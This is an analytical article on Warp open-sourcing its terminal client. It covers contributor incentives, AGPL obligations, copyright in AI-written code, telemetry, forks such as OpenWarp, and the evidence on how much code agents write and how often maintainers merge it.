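The critics' best objection follows from Lloyd's own argument that ideas and checking are now the scarce part of software development. If he is right, Warp is asking volunteers to supply that part for free while it keeps everything it charges for. Warp's staff decide what to merge, and the corrections people make to its agents help improve Oz, which it sells. In the Hacker News thread *Warp is now open-source*, the user arionmiles suspected that Warp's funding was running out and that the release was a "last ditch effort" to have the community build the product.

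Lloyd didn't address the point about funding. He confirmed another reader's guess that Warp sees Claude Code, Codex and Cursor as its rivals, and wrote that "our business is our agent and orchestrator, not our terminal". That explains why Warp could afford to give the client away, but it doesn't explain why anyone should work on it unpaid.

Another commenter suspected Warp of moving its computing costs onto the community, because the company had identified a human bottleneck just as some AI providers became more expensive. This is only partly right, because while people who bring their own coding agents pay for them, Warp pays for the Oz runs it approves on ready issues.

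Whether the exchange is fair depends on what a contributor wants. Someone who needs Chinese text input gets a terminal that handles it, and the AGPL lets them keep using and changing that code whatever Warp does next. Contributors who want a say in the product's direction get less, because although Warp promised to publish its roadmap and hold product discussions in public, its team would still "help guide what gets built, when and how".

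### A late change of mind

Kilo, a competitor, made the most detailed complaint about timing in *Warp Finally Went Open Source*. It pointed out that Roo Code, a coding tool with more than three million installs, had just announced that it would shut down on 15 May, and that SpaceX was about to absorb Cursor. Kilo called this "a land grab opportunity" for Warp. Kilo had the same opportunity, and its post ends by recommending its own product as the more open choice.

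Kilo shows that Warp had a commercial reason to act in April, as Lloyd had more or less said himself, but not that Warp would have waited without that reason. The timing also fits Lloyd's explanation that agents had become good enough to help run a public repository.

The delay lost Warp some goodwill. One Hacker News reader who had been "all in" on Warp a few years earlier called the release long overdue and had already moved on. In Warp's discussion #400, someone who made content for developers said they had uninstalled the program because it was closed-source. Another reader, who had been interested in the early Rust terminal but would never use a closed-source one, called the release a pyrrhic victory because so much of Warp had become about AI.

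### Staff still review the changes

Sceptics also expected employee review to remain the bottleneck, because they doubted Warp would give up creative control. Two weeks after the release, the argument continued on Product Hunt, a site where companies present new products. Lloyd reported on Messina's *Warp Open-Source* page there that more than 500 people had opened hundreds of pull requests in the first week.

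A commenter named Alex Isa expected outsiders who didn't know the codebase well to leave gaps in their specs, and warned that "Oz can't catch what wasn't asked for". Even in Isa's own work with agents, on a codebase Isa knew well, writing the prompt took longer than reading the resulting change.

Petra Donka, replying for Warp, agreed that things can drift at the spec stage, so staff review and adjust contributors' specs before anyone implements them. This is a good way to protect quality, but it gives staff more to read. Safia Abdalla, also replying for Warp, said that maintainers can ask Oz to adjust any contributor's pull request and that the team does this "all the time" to get changes finished. Employees therefore sometimes have to complete outside contributors' work as well as review it.

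Donka said Warp had been continuously changing its internal processes to keep up. Neither side gave figures comparing the staff time an outside change takes with the time needed to build the same thing in-house, a comparison that would settle the dispute.

### People who only wanted a terminal

Many complaints on Hacker News came from people who had liked Warp before it became a product for agents. One had used it daily for over a year, then opened it to find a natural-language prompt in place of the command bar. They knew how to opt out but uninstalled it anyway, because they didn't want their tools to change at random. They would have preferred Warp to announce the feature and leave it off by default. A former paying customer found that a simple button for switching the agent on was gone and that saved prompts no longer worked as before. Someone from Warp apologised and explained how to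 restore most of the old behaviour.

In the other thread, a user called Squarex hoped that somebody would make a lightweight Warp without AI or code editing. Lloyd pointed to the switch that turns off all the AI features. Squarex found it easily, but had also asked, "How would you make money from users like me?" Warp makes no money from such users unless they later pay for its agents, so it has a reason to keep showing agents to people who don't want them. Another user, Sytten, thought Warp was a great terminal but had to go back into the settings after every update to turn off new AI features or undo layout changes.

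Warp usually replied that it had added more settings. One commenter thought this would make the program even more overwhelming, and wanted a company that had decided what its product was. Users can turn off the AI, but the defaults still keep changing. But one user who had disliked the natural-language prompt would now recommend Warp, after an update made it easier to run other companies' agents. Another, called miav, was delighted by the release because open code "more or less" guaranteed that they could keep Warp's command editing without accepting more AI.

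The missing development history matters most to this group, because without it they have to remove the agents from the current code. One commenter excused the omission by saying that old code is tedious to check, and another replied that an AI agent could do it. The first agreed, but pointed out that if the agent found a problem, the company would still have to rewrite the history or leave the problem in public. Warp doesn't seem to have joined this exchange.

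### What Warp owed Alacritty

One critic alleged that the history was missing because Warp wanted to hide how much it had taken from Alacritty. But Warp had publicly described its use of Alacritty years earlier.

A conventional terminal stores the text on the screen in a grid, with one cell per character. Warp said in a 2021 engineering post that it had "started by forking Alacritty's model code", which manages this grid, because the code was fast and already in Rust. Two Alacritty maintainers, Nathan Lilienthal and Joe Wilm, reviewed Warp's early design documents. Warp then found that a single grid didn't suit its blocks because one command's output could overwrite another's, so it gave each command and each output its own grid.

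Warp still uses some of the design it borrowed from Alacritty. Stern writes in *The Block Model Behind Warp's Agentic Development Environment* that the storage for text that can still change began as an adaptation of Alacritty's grid. Warp moves older output into a more compact format. The Hacker News commenter who wrote that Warp's terminal "is just Alacritty" was therefore wrong, though Alacritty did save the company from writing a difficult part from scratch.

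The angriest critic said that Warp had tweaked a fork of Alacritty, used it to raise $50 million and given the project nothing. Sacra dates that funding round to June 2023, more than a year after Warp's public beta. Another commenter suggested that $100,000 of the money, or 0.2 per cent, would have been a decent gesture. Warp's defenders replied that the company had done what the licence allowed. Terminal Trove's *Alacritty vs Warp Terminal* lists Alacritty under the Apache 2.0 and MIT licences, neither of which requires payment. Some thought Alacritty should have used the GPL, which would have stopped Warp from distributing a closed version but wouldn't have required payment either.

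Lloyd replied that Alacritty's developers had helped and that Warp was grateful. One reader thought this made things worse, since Warp had apparently received free labour as well as free code. The Alacritty member who had given the advice then wrote, "I have absolutely no hard feelings." They had been between jobs and happy to help. They felt they had perhaps missed out a little, but blamed themselves more than Warp. They also doubted that money would simply fix things, because people disagreed about what Alacritty should work on. Warp replied by offering to sponsor the project, but several commenters said that Alacritty doesn't accept donations.

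Warp followed the licence and gave credit, and the person best placed to complain did not complain. But the offer of money in that thread came nearly three years after the funding round, and only after strangers had objected. The AGPL also makes the relationship unequal. Warp could put Alacritty's code into a closed product, but if Alacritty copied Warp's improvements, it would have to offer the combined program under the AGPL unless Warp gave it separate permission.

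### Cal.com closes its code

One Hacker News reader asked whether Warp was afraid of junk pull requests written by AI, which the reader believed had driven the scheduling company Cal.com to close its code. But Cal.com said the "one simple reason" was security when it announced the decision on 14 April, two weeks before Warp's release (Pumfleet, 2026, *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*).

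Pumfleet argues that breaking into an application used to take a skilled attacker a lot of time, but AI can now scan an entire open codebase for weaknesses. Cal.com had also seen a wave of AI security products that each found different flaws, so it couldn't tell when its code was safe. It decided to protect its customers' data by hiding the code, and released a separate version for hobbyists, Cal.diy, under the MIT licence. By then its production code had diverged significantly from that version, with rewritten login and data-handling systems.

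FOSS Force called this "security through obscurity" and predicted that it would fail. It's FOSS accepted that AI can find vulnerabilities in open code, but corrected Pumfleet's main example, a 27-year-old flaw that AI had uncovered. The flaw was in the OpenBSD operating system, whose developers had since fixed it, so the example also shows defenders benefiting from open code. Similarly, Lloyd was pleased when outsiders' security tools found flaws in Warp.

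Rudra (2026), in *Good News! AI-first Warp Terminal is Now Open Source*, told readers to compare Warp with Cal.com. The two companies differ less than the headlines suggest, because Cal.com closed the code behind a service that holds its customers' data, and Warp has never opened its server code. The difference is in the program that runs on the user's own machine, which Warp opened after its users had long asked to inspect it.

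### Projects that restrict AI-written code

Other projects do face the flood of pull requests that the Hacker News reader had in mind, and have written rules against it. RedMonk's *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source*, a survey of 86 major organisations, found that most of those with a formal policy allow AI-assisted contributions, under conditions that vary widely. Complete bans are most common among low-level system projects, where reviewers have the least time.

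webpack's *AI Usage Policy* is among the permissive ones. Contributors to webpack, a tool that packages code for websites, may use any AI they like, but they must read everything it writes before asking someone else to, and they remain fully accountable for it. Kyverno, a tool for managing cloud software, introduced a policy after somebody opened 20 pull requests in 15 minutes. CNCF's *Sustaining open source in the age of generative AI* (2026) attributes that decision to the limits of human attention and not to hostility towards AI. At the strict end is the programming language Zig. According to *The new threshold for open-source contributions* (2026), its code of conduct forbids contributors to use language models even for translation, brainstorming or finding security holes.

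Ghostty is the closest comparison because it is also a terminal and its developers like AI. On the day of Warp's release, Ghostty's creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, asked whether Warp wanted to use Ghostty's code, and Lloyd said the two were discussing it. Ghostty takes AI-generated code from outsiders only for issues its maintainers have already accepted. They close other AI-generated pull requests immediately and ban people who submit bad ones. The maintainer who announced this called it an "anti-idiot stance", not an anti-AI one, and said many of the maintainers use AI daily.

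codenote's *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop* dates the policy to 22 January 2026, by which time bad pull requests had increased roughly tenfold. The effort of writing code used to keep careless contributors away, and agents had removed it. In February, Ghostty began requiring newcomers to introduce themselves in their own words and get a maintainer to vouch for them before they could submit code. Willison (2026) describes Hashimoto's tool for this, Vouch, as a response to a "deluge of worthless AI-generated PRs".

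Warp also ties outside code to issues it has approved, but it disagrees with Ghostty about what contributors need to know. Ghostty's *AI Usage Policy* requires them to be able to explain their changes without help from AI, whereas Warp invites contributions from people who can't read Rust. Ghostty checks the person first, which takes little work but turns away competent strangers who don't want to ask for permission. Warp lets strangers submit code and has Oz check it, so it has to pay for the agent and rely on its judgement.

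Godot, an open-source game engine, went further by announcing stricter rules for contributors on 30 June 2026, according to Outlook Respawn's *Godot Bans AI-Generated Code With Stricter Contributor Rules* (2026). In February, its maintainer Rémi Verschelde had said that judging AI-generated pull requests was becoming "increasingly draining and demoralizing", as PC Gamer's *Open-source game engine Godot is drowning in 'AI slop' code contributions* reported. He asked for money to pay more maintainers.

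Godot's *Contribution policy 2026* bars autonomous agents and substantial pieces of AI-written code. Contributors may use AI for menial tasks such as code completion, but must disclose any AI help in writing the code. They may not send maintainers AI-generated text, except translations of text a person wrote. Anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests needs permission before adding a feature or reorganising a lot of code.

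Godot agrees with Warp about the problem. It calls review its largest bottleneck and says that AI has made pull requests easier to write without making them easier to check. But Godot's reviewers volunteer partly to teach newcomers, some of whom may become maintainers. If a contributor just passes the comments to a language model, the reviewer has taught nobody, and Godot argues that the model can't learn from them either. Warp's self-improvement loop partly answers that last point by turning corrections into instructions for later runs. But while this improves Oz's instructions, it doesn't train another person to review code. Warp can manage without new volunteer maintainers for as long as it can pay its engineers to review code.

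## How open the software is in practice

Anyone may read, change, share and sell Warp's client code, and the client works as a plain terminal without an account. The built-in agent is much less open. It requires an account, and at the end of November 2026 its prompts still went through Warp's servers, even when users supplied their own model. Warp's staff also decide what goes into the official version.

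### What the AGPL requires of other companies

Warp licenses the client under the AGPL, except for the two interface packages, which use the MIT licence. Section 2 of the AGPL makes its permissions "irrevocable provided the stated conditions are met", so Warp can't revoke the licence for versions it has already published. Most of the conditions apply only when someone gives other people a copy, known in the licence as "conveying".

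A competitor that adapts the client and sells it must, under sections 5 and 6 of the AGPL, license the whole modified program under the AGPL and give its customers the source. It may charge any price for a copy, but section 10 bars it from charging a royalty for the rights the licence grants, so its first customer could legally give the program away. The competitor therefore can't turn the client into a closed product, which is what Lloyd had seen other companies do with VS Code.

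A competitor can still study how Warp solved a problem and write its own version, because copyright protects code, not ideas. It can also use the MIT-licensed interface packages in a closed program. It could probably copy Warp's arrangement of an open client and a closed server too, if the server is a separate program that only exchanges messages with the client.

A company that modifies Warp for its own staff has almost no obligations. Section 2 of the license lets it run modified copies "without conditions" as long as it doesn't distribute them, and installing the program on employees' machines generally counts as the company's own use. It may also hire outside developers to make the changes, provided they do so exclusively for the company. It has to supply the source code once it gives the modified program to customers or another firm.

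Section 13 covers hosted services and requires modified versions to offer their source to "all users interacting with it remotely through a computer network". A firm that altered Warp's client and let customers operate it remotely on the firm's servers would have to offer them the source. The ordinary GPL wouldn't require this, because those customers never receive a copy. Section 13 applies only to modified versions, so a firm could host the client unchanged without this duty. Warp also has a version of the client that runs in a web browser. Anyone serving such a version sends each visitor a copy of the program, so the normal distribution rules apply too.

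Under section 8, a company that breaks these conditions loses its licence, but gets it back if it fixes a first violation within 30 days of receiving notice. If it doesn't, it is copying without permission, and the copyright owner can sue.

### What Warp may do with the code

The AGPL's conditions don't bind Warp for the code it owns, because a copyright owner doesn't need a licence to copy its own work. Warp can combine that code with closed-source parts, sell it on other terms to a company that doesn't want the AGPL's terms, or release the next version under a stricter licence.

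Outside contributors normally keep the copyright in the code they write. Under GitHub's terms of service, code added to a licensed repository is covered by that repository's licence unless the contributor has agreed to something else. Some companies therefore ask contributors to sign an agreement that gives the company wider rights.

Warp's contributing guide had no such agreement in June 2026, and neither did the contributing page in its documentation on 18 November. This is only weak evidence that Warp doesn't ask for one, since many projects present the agreement through an automated check on a contributor's first pull request.

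If contributors give Warp broad rights to their code, Warp can use it in closed products and change the licence of later versions without asking them. The contributors would still have only the AGPL's permissions over Warp's code.

If they don't, Warp can use their contributions to the main client only on the same terms as everyone else. To sell a closed version, it would have to get each contributor's permission or replace their code. Warp (2026) counted 211 contributors on its public dashboard in early December, apparently including staff. Asking every outside contributor would be tedious, though Warp could easily rewrite many of the small fixes.

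Without an agreement, Warp's official builds could also raise a problem, because they depend on a configuration tool that Warp keeps private. Section 1 of the AGPL defines source to include the code needed to run the program, so an outside contributor could argue that Warp has to supply that tool with any official build containing their work. Warp could answer that the tool only provides settings and that the public variant runs without it.

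### Copyright in code that agents wrote

The AGPL can impose conditions only because copying code without permission is normally illegal. If nobody owns the copyright in a piece of code, nobody needs Warp's permission to copy it, and the conditions have no force. This problem matters more for Warp than for most open projects because Warp wants agents to do most of its coding.

US copyright law protects only human authorship. The second part of the US Copyright Office's report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2025, concluded that people can hold copyright in work they make with AI's help, but that prompts alone don't give them enough control over the output to count as its authors. They can hold copyright in their own writing where it remains recognisable in the output, and in any creative selection, arrangement or alteration they add. The Office decides this case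 by case. It had earlier refused to register an image for which the artist, Jason Allen, had entered at least 624 prompts.

In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington took the same view of authorship in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler had applied to register a picture and named his AI system as its only author, and the court held that an author must be human. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. The ruling doesn't settle how much a person has to contribute, because Thaler's application named no human author at all.

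Neither the report nor the ruling deals with a repository like Warp's, so what follows is inference. In Warp's process, a contributor writes a product spec and owns that text. But copyright doesn't cover the behaviours the spec describes, and hardly any of its wording will be recognisable in the finished Rust code. The tech spec names new data types and interfaces, so a little more of its wording may appear in the code. An agent then writes the program. If a Warp engineer rewrites part of it by hand, Warp probably owns that part. Only telling the agent to try another approach probably wouldn't give Warp ownership of the result, because that looks like another prompt.

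Most of the client's protection therefore probably comes from its older code, since people presumably wrote nearly all of the 2022 beta. A rival that took the entire client would copy a lot of human-written code, and Warp could enforce the AGPL over it. Warp would have a much weaker case against someone who put a single agent-written module in a closed product. As agents replace more of the older code, the licence can protect less of the program.

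Warp would also have to identify the AI-generated code before suing for infringement. The owner of a US work must first apply for registration and wait for the Copyright Office's decision, and the Office expects applicants to disclose and exclude AI-generated material unless there is very little of it. The commit records may help Warp identify that code, though a defendant could use them too. At the end of April, Warp added a setting that controls whether Oz lists itself as a co-author of the commits and pull requests it creates.

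Warp could try to enforce the licence as a contract instead. In *Artifex v. Hancom*, a federal court in California allowed a claim for breach of contract under the GPL to go forward in 2017. Section 9 of the AGPL treats modifying or distributing the program as acceptance of the licence, on the ground that nothing else permits either. But if the code has no copyright, the law already permits both, and Warp would struggle to show that the copier had accepted the licence.

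The same reasoning makes a contributor agreement less important. Someone who submits a patch written entirely by an agent may have no copyright in it. Warp and its competitors could then use the patch in closed products without asking. Lloyd chose the AGPL partly for competitive protection, which weakens as agents write more of the code.

### Running the client without an account

Warp dropped the login requirement for its terminal well before the April 2026 release. Its *Lifting the login requirement* reminded users that being logged out didn't mean being offline, and that they still had to opt out of telemetry, the automatic reporting of how people use a program.

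According to Warp's support page as of August 2025, Warp needed an internet connection the first time a user opened it. It then created a unique user ID to meter AI use, and attached the ID to an anonymous account if the user stayed logged out. After that, the core terminal worked offline.

The AI features have since become more dependent on an account. In a release of 3 July 2026, Warp changed its setup process to keep AI on for people who create an account, including those who use other companies' agents, and to defer it for people who skip the sign-in. The same release removed the login screen's option to disable AI. Someone who only wants a terminal can still skip the sign-in.

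These distinctions were not obvious to everyone. In the launch discussion on Warp's GitHub page, one user asked whether they could bring their own model and skip the login, and another complained that the software still required a login. A third called the client open source "but not open source at the same time", because Warp still controlled access to its core.

### What the client sent at startup

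Around the time of the release, the Hacker News user egorfine asked whether Warp contacted any service that the user hadn't explicitly enabled. Another user, mzajc, replied that it made five requests before its window appeared. Two went to Warp's own servers, one to check for a new version and one to fetch a list of AI models. The other three sent telemetry to RudderStack, a data-collection service, including a persistent identifier, the operating system, the Warp version, and the event's name and details.

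mzajc also found that telemetry turned itself back on when the terminal restarted, after the user had switched it off. To show how much Warp could record while running, mzajc linked to a file in the newly public source that listed the events and ran to about 7,000 lines.

Aloke Desai of Warp replied that the restart problem was "a very bad bug introduced yesterday" that affected only new users. He linked to pull request 9438 and promised a release with the fix within hours. Warp doesn't list the fix in its changes for 29 April or 6 May, so it's unclear from the release notes when users got it.

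Desai also said users could disable telemetry before Warp sent any. That is hard to reconcile with the three telemetry events before the window opened, and he didn't address the contradiction. He pointed out that users could turn off crash reports and view every request in a network log inside the program. But in the release of 27 April, Warp had stopped writing that log to disk and begun keeping only 50 entries in memory, so someone who opens it after a busy session may no longer find the startup requests.

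Desai also said that people who compile the open-source build get no telemetry or crash reporting. This is probably the most useful answer for anyone worried about privacy, but they have to build the program themselves. Most users run Warp's official build and rely on its settings working.

The episode still counts in favour of opening the client, because an outsider could match the network traffic to the code that produced it, and a Warp engineer responded with a public fix. egorfine was impressed by the explanation but not reassured, and thought a terminal that opened any connection on its own had already lost its reputation.

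### Why the agent needs Warp's servers

Part of the agent's harness runs on Warp's closed servers, so connecting the agent directly to a local model isn't simple. In its GitHub discussion *Local and arbitrary model support*, Warp said that moving the whole harness to the client would take a fair amount of work. It asked users which approach they preferred and whether using a local model had to mean that no data passed through Warp's servers.

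Most of those who answered the second question said yes. One, whose company barred outside model providers, would happily have paid for a licence but needed a guarantee that no data would reach Warp. Another argued that a self-hosted model doesn't help a regulated company if its prompts and code still pass through someone else's harness, and suggested that Warp show which data goes where for each provider.

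Some users had already started building their own solutions. One first tried to write a replacement for Warp's server, hoping to leave the client unchanged. This failed because the server did more than relay requests to a model. It had its own tools and ran the agent's loop, the repeated cycle in which the model chooses a step, uses a tool and reads the result. The user eventually built an agent into the client instead.

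### OpenWarp, the fork that removed the server

The developers at zerx-lab made the same change and published it as a fork called OpenWarp, which was on Hacker News within days of Warp's release. Lloyd replied in zerx-lab's thread that it was cool to see the excitement and that Warp itself would add support for users' own models.

OpenWarp, a fork of Warp, keeps the terminal, including its blocks and keyboard shortcuts, and replaces the part that depends on Warp's cloud. According to zerx-lab's README as of 3 May, OpenWarp connects directly to the model provider the user chooses and stores API keys in a local file. It runs 18 tools on the user's machine for tasks such as reading files and running shell commands. It sends no telemetry and turns Warp's cloud agents off by default.

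The developers also had to supply new system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request, because Warp assembles its own on the server. They adapted eight sets from opencode, an open-source coding agent, and made them editable. OpenWarp was then at an early stage and had no official release, so users had to compile it.

Later in May the same organisation had a fork called Zap. The name is less like Warp's, which is sensible because a copyright licence like the AGPL doesn't grant rights to a company's trademark. zerx-lab's *Zap* needs no account, keeps telemetry off by default and adds a manager for remote machines. The developers had earlier planned to keep merging Warp's changes into OpenWarp, but they describe Zap as based on Warp for now and "evolving independently going forward", so its users may get fewer of Warp's later improvements.

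### Bringing your own model to the official client

On 20 May 2026, about three weeks after the release, Warp let people on its Free plan use their own keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, which had required a paid plan. It also added custom endpoints, so users could connect other services that accept requests in OpenAI's format. Both were free for individuals and for companies with up to ten people. Larger companies needed a Business or Enterprise plan and paid for the time agents spent working on Warp's systems, in addition to paying for the model.

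This changed who supplied and billed for the model, but the data still took the same route and users still had to log in. Besides the small harness for local models, Warp planned to support the Agent Client Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to other programs. Both would run entirely on the user's machine without a login.

Warp added support for Anthropic's request format in July, and in September it let people use their ChatGPT subscriptions with its agent. The October release notes contain fixes for agents connected through the Agent Client Protocol, so Warp had built at least some support for it by then. But until a fix on 3 November, the client could block a user's own endpoint when their Warp credits ran out, even if they were paying another provider for the model.

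The local harness isn't in the release notes up to 12 November or among the main changes Warp lists up to 3 December. In documentation from 28 November, Warp says that when someone uses a custom endpoint, the prompt, its context, the endpoint's address and the key all pass through Warp's servers. Warp doesn't keep the key. But its agreements with model providers not to retain data don't cover these requests, so users have to check their own provider's rules.

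Warp's servers send the request, so they must be able to reach the endpoint over the public internet. Warp rejects addresses on the user's own machine or private network. For someone running a model on a laptop with Ollama, a popular program for this, Warp suggests opening a public tunnel to it. A prompt then travels from the laptop to Warp and back through the tunnel to the model on the same laptop, and the answer returns the same way. OpenWarp's users only need to enter Ollama's local address.

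| Way of using AI | Where the model runs | Do prompts pass through Warp's servers? |
|---|---|---|
| Warp's agent with Warp's models | With Warp's providers | Yes |
| Warp's agent with a custom endpoint | With the user's provider | Yes |
| Warp's agent with a local model | On the user's machine | Yes, and through a public tunnel |
| Claude Code or Codex, run as a program in the terminal | With that agent's provider | No need, since the agent contacts its own provider |
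| OpenWarp or Zap | With a provider or on the user's machine | No |

Warp's automatic model selection uses only the models Warp supplies, even if the user has set up a personal endpoint. Cloud agents can't use personal endpoints.

### Who controls the official version

Warp's staff have the final say over outside changes. This doesn't conflict with the AGPL, which governs what people may do with the code but doesn't require Warp to accept their changes.

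FOSS Force expected friction between open-source developers and a company that wants AI to do most of the work. It predicted that before the end of 2026 community leaders would ask Warp to donate the software to a foundation, and that any attempt to tie the client to Oz would probably trigger a fork. The first forks came sooner, because the agent already depended on Warp's servers.

Forking is the strongest right the licence gives people who disagree with Warp, but a fork takes continuing work. The user who built a local agent into the client, and described it in Warp's discussion, uses that version every day and regularly updates it to match Warp's latest code. They would still rather not maintain a fork and were looking forward to Warp building the feature itself.

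## Whether agents do most of the work, and how well

In Warp's open repository, Oz triages every new issue and reviews every pull request before an employee does. Lloyd put the number of code reviews in the thousands, according to Segner. Warp wanted agents to write the code too, but it is much less clear how much of it they write. Three published figures, of about 60%, 90% and 30%, each measure something different, and none is the share of outside contributions that agents wrote.

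### Three figures for agents' share of the work

Warp first published its figures for agent work before it opened the code, so they describe how its own employees worked. Lloyd wrote on 10 February 2026, eleven weeks before the release, that Oz was "writing 60% of our PRs". By 4 March Warp's marketing page said that Oz created more than 60% of merged pull requests and that Warp had launched over 6,700 agents in 30 days to build Warp and Oz. Reporters covering the release repeated both numbers, but they wrote that the 6,700 agents had been launched in the past month and changed "created" to "managed". "Managed" is a weaker claim, because Oz now manages every outside pull request in some sense, including any that a person wrote by hand.

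OpenAI's *Warp's big bet on building open source with GPT‑5.5* (2026), a customer story published on 27 May, gives the highest share: agents "co-create" around 90% of Warp's internal pull requests. An engineer who asks Claude Code for one function and types the rest has arguably co-created a pull request with an agent, so the figure is probably close to the share of pull requests that involved an agent at all. OpenAI, which sponsors the repository and supplies Warp with models, doesn't explain how the figure was calculated.

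On 18 August Warp (2026) announced Warp Factories, a product that lets companies run their own software factories. In *Introducing Warp Factories*, Lloyd wrote that Warp was automating about 30% of its tasks this way. In his June memo, he had counted a change as automatic only if an agent did everything from triage to monitoring, and had admitted that Warp wasn't yet measuring the share. He doesn't say whether the August figure uses that definition. It may not, because in the same post he describes factories that keep people at key decision points, so an employee may have approved the spec or read the code. He also advises starting with the easier work. If Warp did the same, 30% of the tasks could be much less than 30% of the effort.

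| Share | Published | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About 60% | February 2026 | Warp's pull requests that Oz writes |
| About 90% | May 2026 | Warp's internal pull requests in which an agent has a part |
| About 30% | August 2026 | Warp's tasks that its factories automate |

All three can be true at once. Suppose that Warp's engineers finish 100 tasks and that each task produces one merged pull request. The numbers below are invented to match the published shares:

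| How the task gets done | Tasks | Oz writes the code | An agent takes part | A factory automates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The factory takes it from triage to reviewed code | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| An engineer starts Oz and steers it | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| An engineer codes with Claude Code or another agent | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| An engineer writes it by hand | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 90 | 30 |

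In this example, agents contribute to nine changes out of ten, yet people direct 70 of the 100 tasks. Warp's real breakdown surely differs, because the three figures span six months in which its use of agents was growing, and a task can produce several pull requests or none.

Two other percentages are easy to mistake for results of this kind. Warp's March marketing page advertises a 97% "acceptance rate for code diffs". The page doesn't define the term, but it presumably counts how often users accept an edit that an agent proposes on their own machine, well before anyone decides whether to merge it. In July, Lloyd talked to Latent Space about raising the share of pull requests merged automatically from 20% to 30% and eventually perhaps 60%, but he was describing what companies in general would try to do, not what Warp had done.

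### What the open repository shows

More than 500 people had opened pull requests by 12 May, and Lloyd guessed in his interview with Software Engineering Daily that Warp had merged work from about a hundred of them, or roughly one in five after two weeks. This isn't a merge rate, because it counts people rather than pull requests, and many of their pull requests must still have been in review.

Some of those people contributed a lot. Anshul Garg got more than 16 pull requests into Warp in the first few days, Lloyd wrote in FOSS Force. Dagdu, who had fixed image dragging, came back to repair the detection of Apple's Xcode tools and improve the `/feedback` skill. This work was useful to Warp, as were the fixes for Asian-language input and the FreeBSD port. But it is poor evidence about agents, because Lloyd doesn't say whether people or agents wrote any of this code. He does say that most of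 the people making changes are developers, so they could have written it themselves.

Warp's dashboard listed 211 contributors in early December, far fewer than those 500, but it doesn't define a contributor. If it counts only people whose code Warp has merged, the number has about doubled since mid-May. Several of the dashboard's charts cover only the past month, though, and if the list of contributors does too, the figure doesn't show a trend. The five most active contributors had made 203 contributions in total. The top one had 72, and Garg was fifth with 19, which added 243 lines of code. The dashboard also reports 2,656,681 lines contributed, more than double the million-odd lines that Lloyd gives as the size of the client. The total probably includes code that was later replaced, or the original upload.

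The dashboard charts issues opened, pull requests opened and pull requests merged for only the past month, which isn't enough to calculate a merge rate for the seven months since the release. Even for that month, dividing merges by openings would be misleading, because some of the merged pull requests were opened earlier and some of the new ones are still pending. A card on the same page shows 38 merged pull requests and 120 opened issues, but these are apparently one contributor's numbers rather than the repository's, since the card sits beside a personal rank and an invitation to sign in.

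GitHub numbers a repository's issues, pull requests and discussions in a single sequence, so the numbers give a rough idea of how many are opened. Dagdu's report, just after the release, was #9545, and Warp's release notes of 12 November cite #16811. If both numbers belong to the same repository, people and agents opened about 7,300 items in six and a half months, or around 37 a day. A small company would struggle to read that many without agents.

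The strongest sign that agents were not doing most of the implementation is the backlog of 1,300 ready-to-implement issues in Lloyd's June memo. The memo doesn't explain why these issues remained unimplemented even though Warp had agents and a sponsor for the computing. The backlog may have shrunk since then.

Outsiders can't easily count agent-written code, because the public record doesn't distinguish contributors who used an agent without saying so from those who wrote every line themselves. Amplifying's *Warp*, a page in an index of coding agents, attributes 29,900 public commits across GitHub to Warp's agent as of 9 June. It gives the number low confidence because Warp doesn't sign its agent's work by default, and it cautions that a signature doesn't prove that the agent was the only author or that it worked alone.

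### Why the star count says little

Warp has often cited its GitHub stars, which rose from about 25,000 before the release to more than 56,000 a week after it. It got the first 25,000 before it published the code. RepoMind's copy of the README from February 2026 still describes the repository as an "issues-only repo".

The later stars mainly reflect the publicity around the release. The repository gained about 31,000 stars in one week and only about 10,000 more by early December, when the dashboard showed 66,200. A star takes one click and doesn't show whether the person went on to build the program, report a bug or change any code, or whether an agent did the work. Amplifying also warns that the stars reflect interest in the terminal and don't purely measure use of Warp's agent.

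### How often maintainers accept agents' code elsewhere

Warp hasn't published data comparing the outcomes of agent-written changes with those of other changes, so the best evidence on quality comes from other projects. *VeeReview* (2026) reports that the AIDev dataset holds 932,791 pull requests by coding agents from 116,211 repositories. Abujadallah and colleagues, cited in *VeeReview*, used the same dataset and found that projects rejected 46.41% of the fixes that agents proposed.

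That number means little without knowing how the same maintainers treat pull requests by people. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared 1,059 pull requests by agents, almost all of them by the coding agent Devin, with 953 by humans in five repositories. Maintainers merged 41% of the agents' pull requests and 80% of the humans'. The agents' merge rate was lower in every repository, by between 16 and 58 percentage points.

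It would be natural to conclude that the agents' code was about half as good, but the study's details point to something more complicated. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agent pull requests and 53% of the human ones. After approval, the two groups did equally well, at 95% and 96% merged. Without approval, 12% of the agents' pull requests went in anyway, compared with 61% of the humans'. Multiplying these out gives approximately the following:

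| Out of 100 pull requests | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Merged after someone else approved | 33 | 51 |
| Merged without that approval | 8 | 29 |
| Not merged | 59 | 20 |

So slightly more than half of the gap comes from work that nobody else had approved, and in 88% of those human cases the author merged it. Merging your own work without approval is a privilege of trusted insiders more than a sign of good code, and outside contributors at Warp can't do it, whether or not they use agents. The remaining 18 points come from a second person approving agents' work less often. They are better evidence about quality, though the study doesn't establish why the approvers decided as they did.

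*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports that Watanabe and colleagues compared pull requests created with Claude Code to human-written ones from the same people in the same projects. The Claude Code ones were still merged less often, so the difference is not just that weaker programmers use agents more.

The same survey describes why agents' pull requests fail. Ehsani and colleagues checked rejected pull requests by hand and found that the most common causes were abandonment by reviewers, duplication of other work, and failed builds or tests. Hindi and colleagues found mostly functional failures among rejected pull requests with review comments, but most rejected pull requests were closed without any comments on the code. Destefanis and colleagues found that larger changes were less likely to be merged for every agent they studied.

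Warp's process addresses some of these problems. The triage agent looks for duplicates, the readiness labels stop people from coding things Warp doesn't want, and failed builds show up before an employee gets involved. But Warp also lets several people work on the same issue and picks the best result, which must produce some duplicates.

### Passing the tests isn't enough

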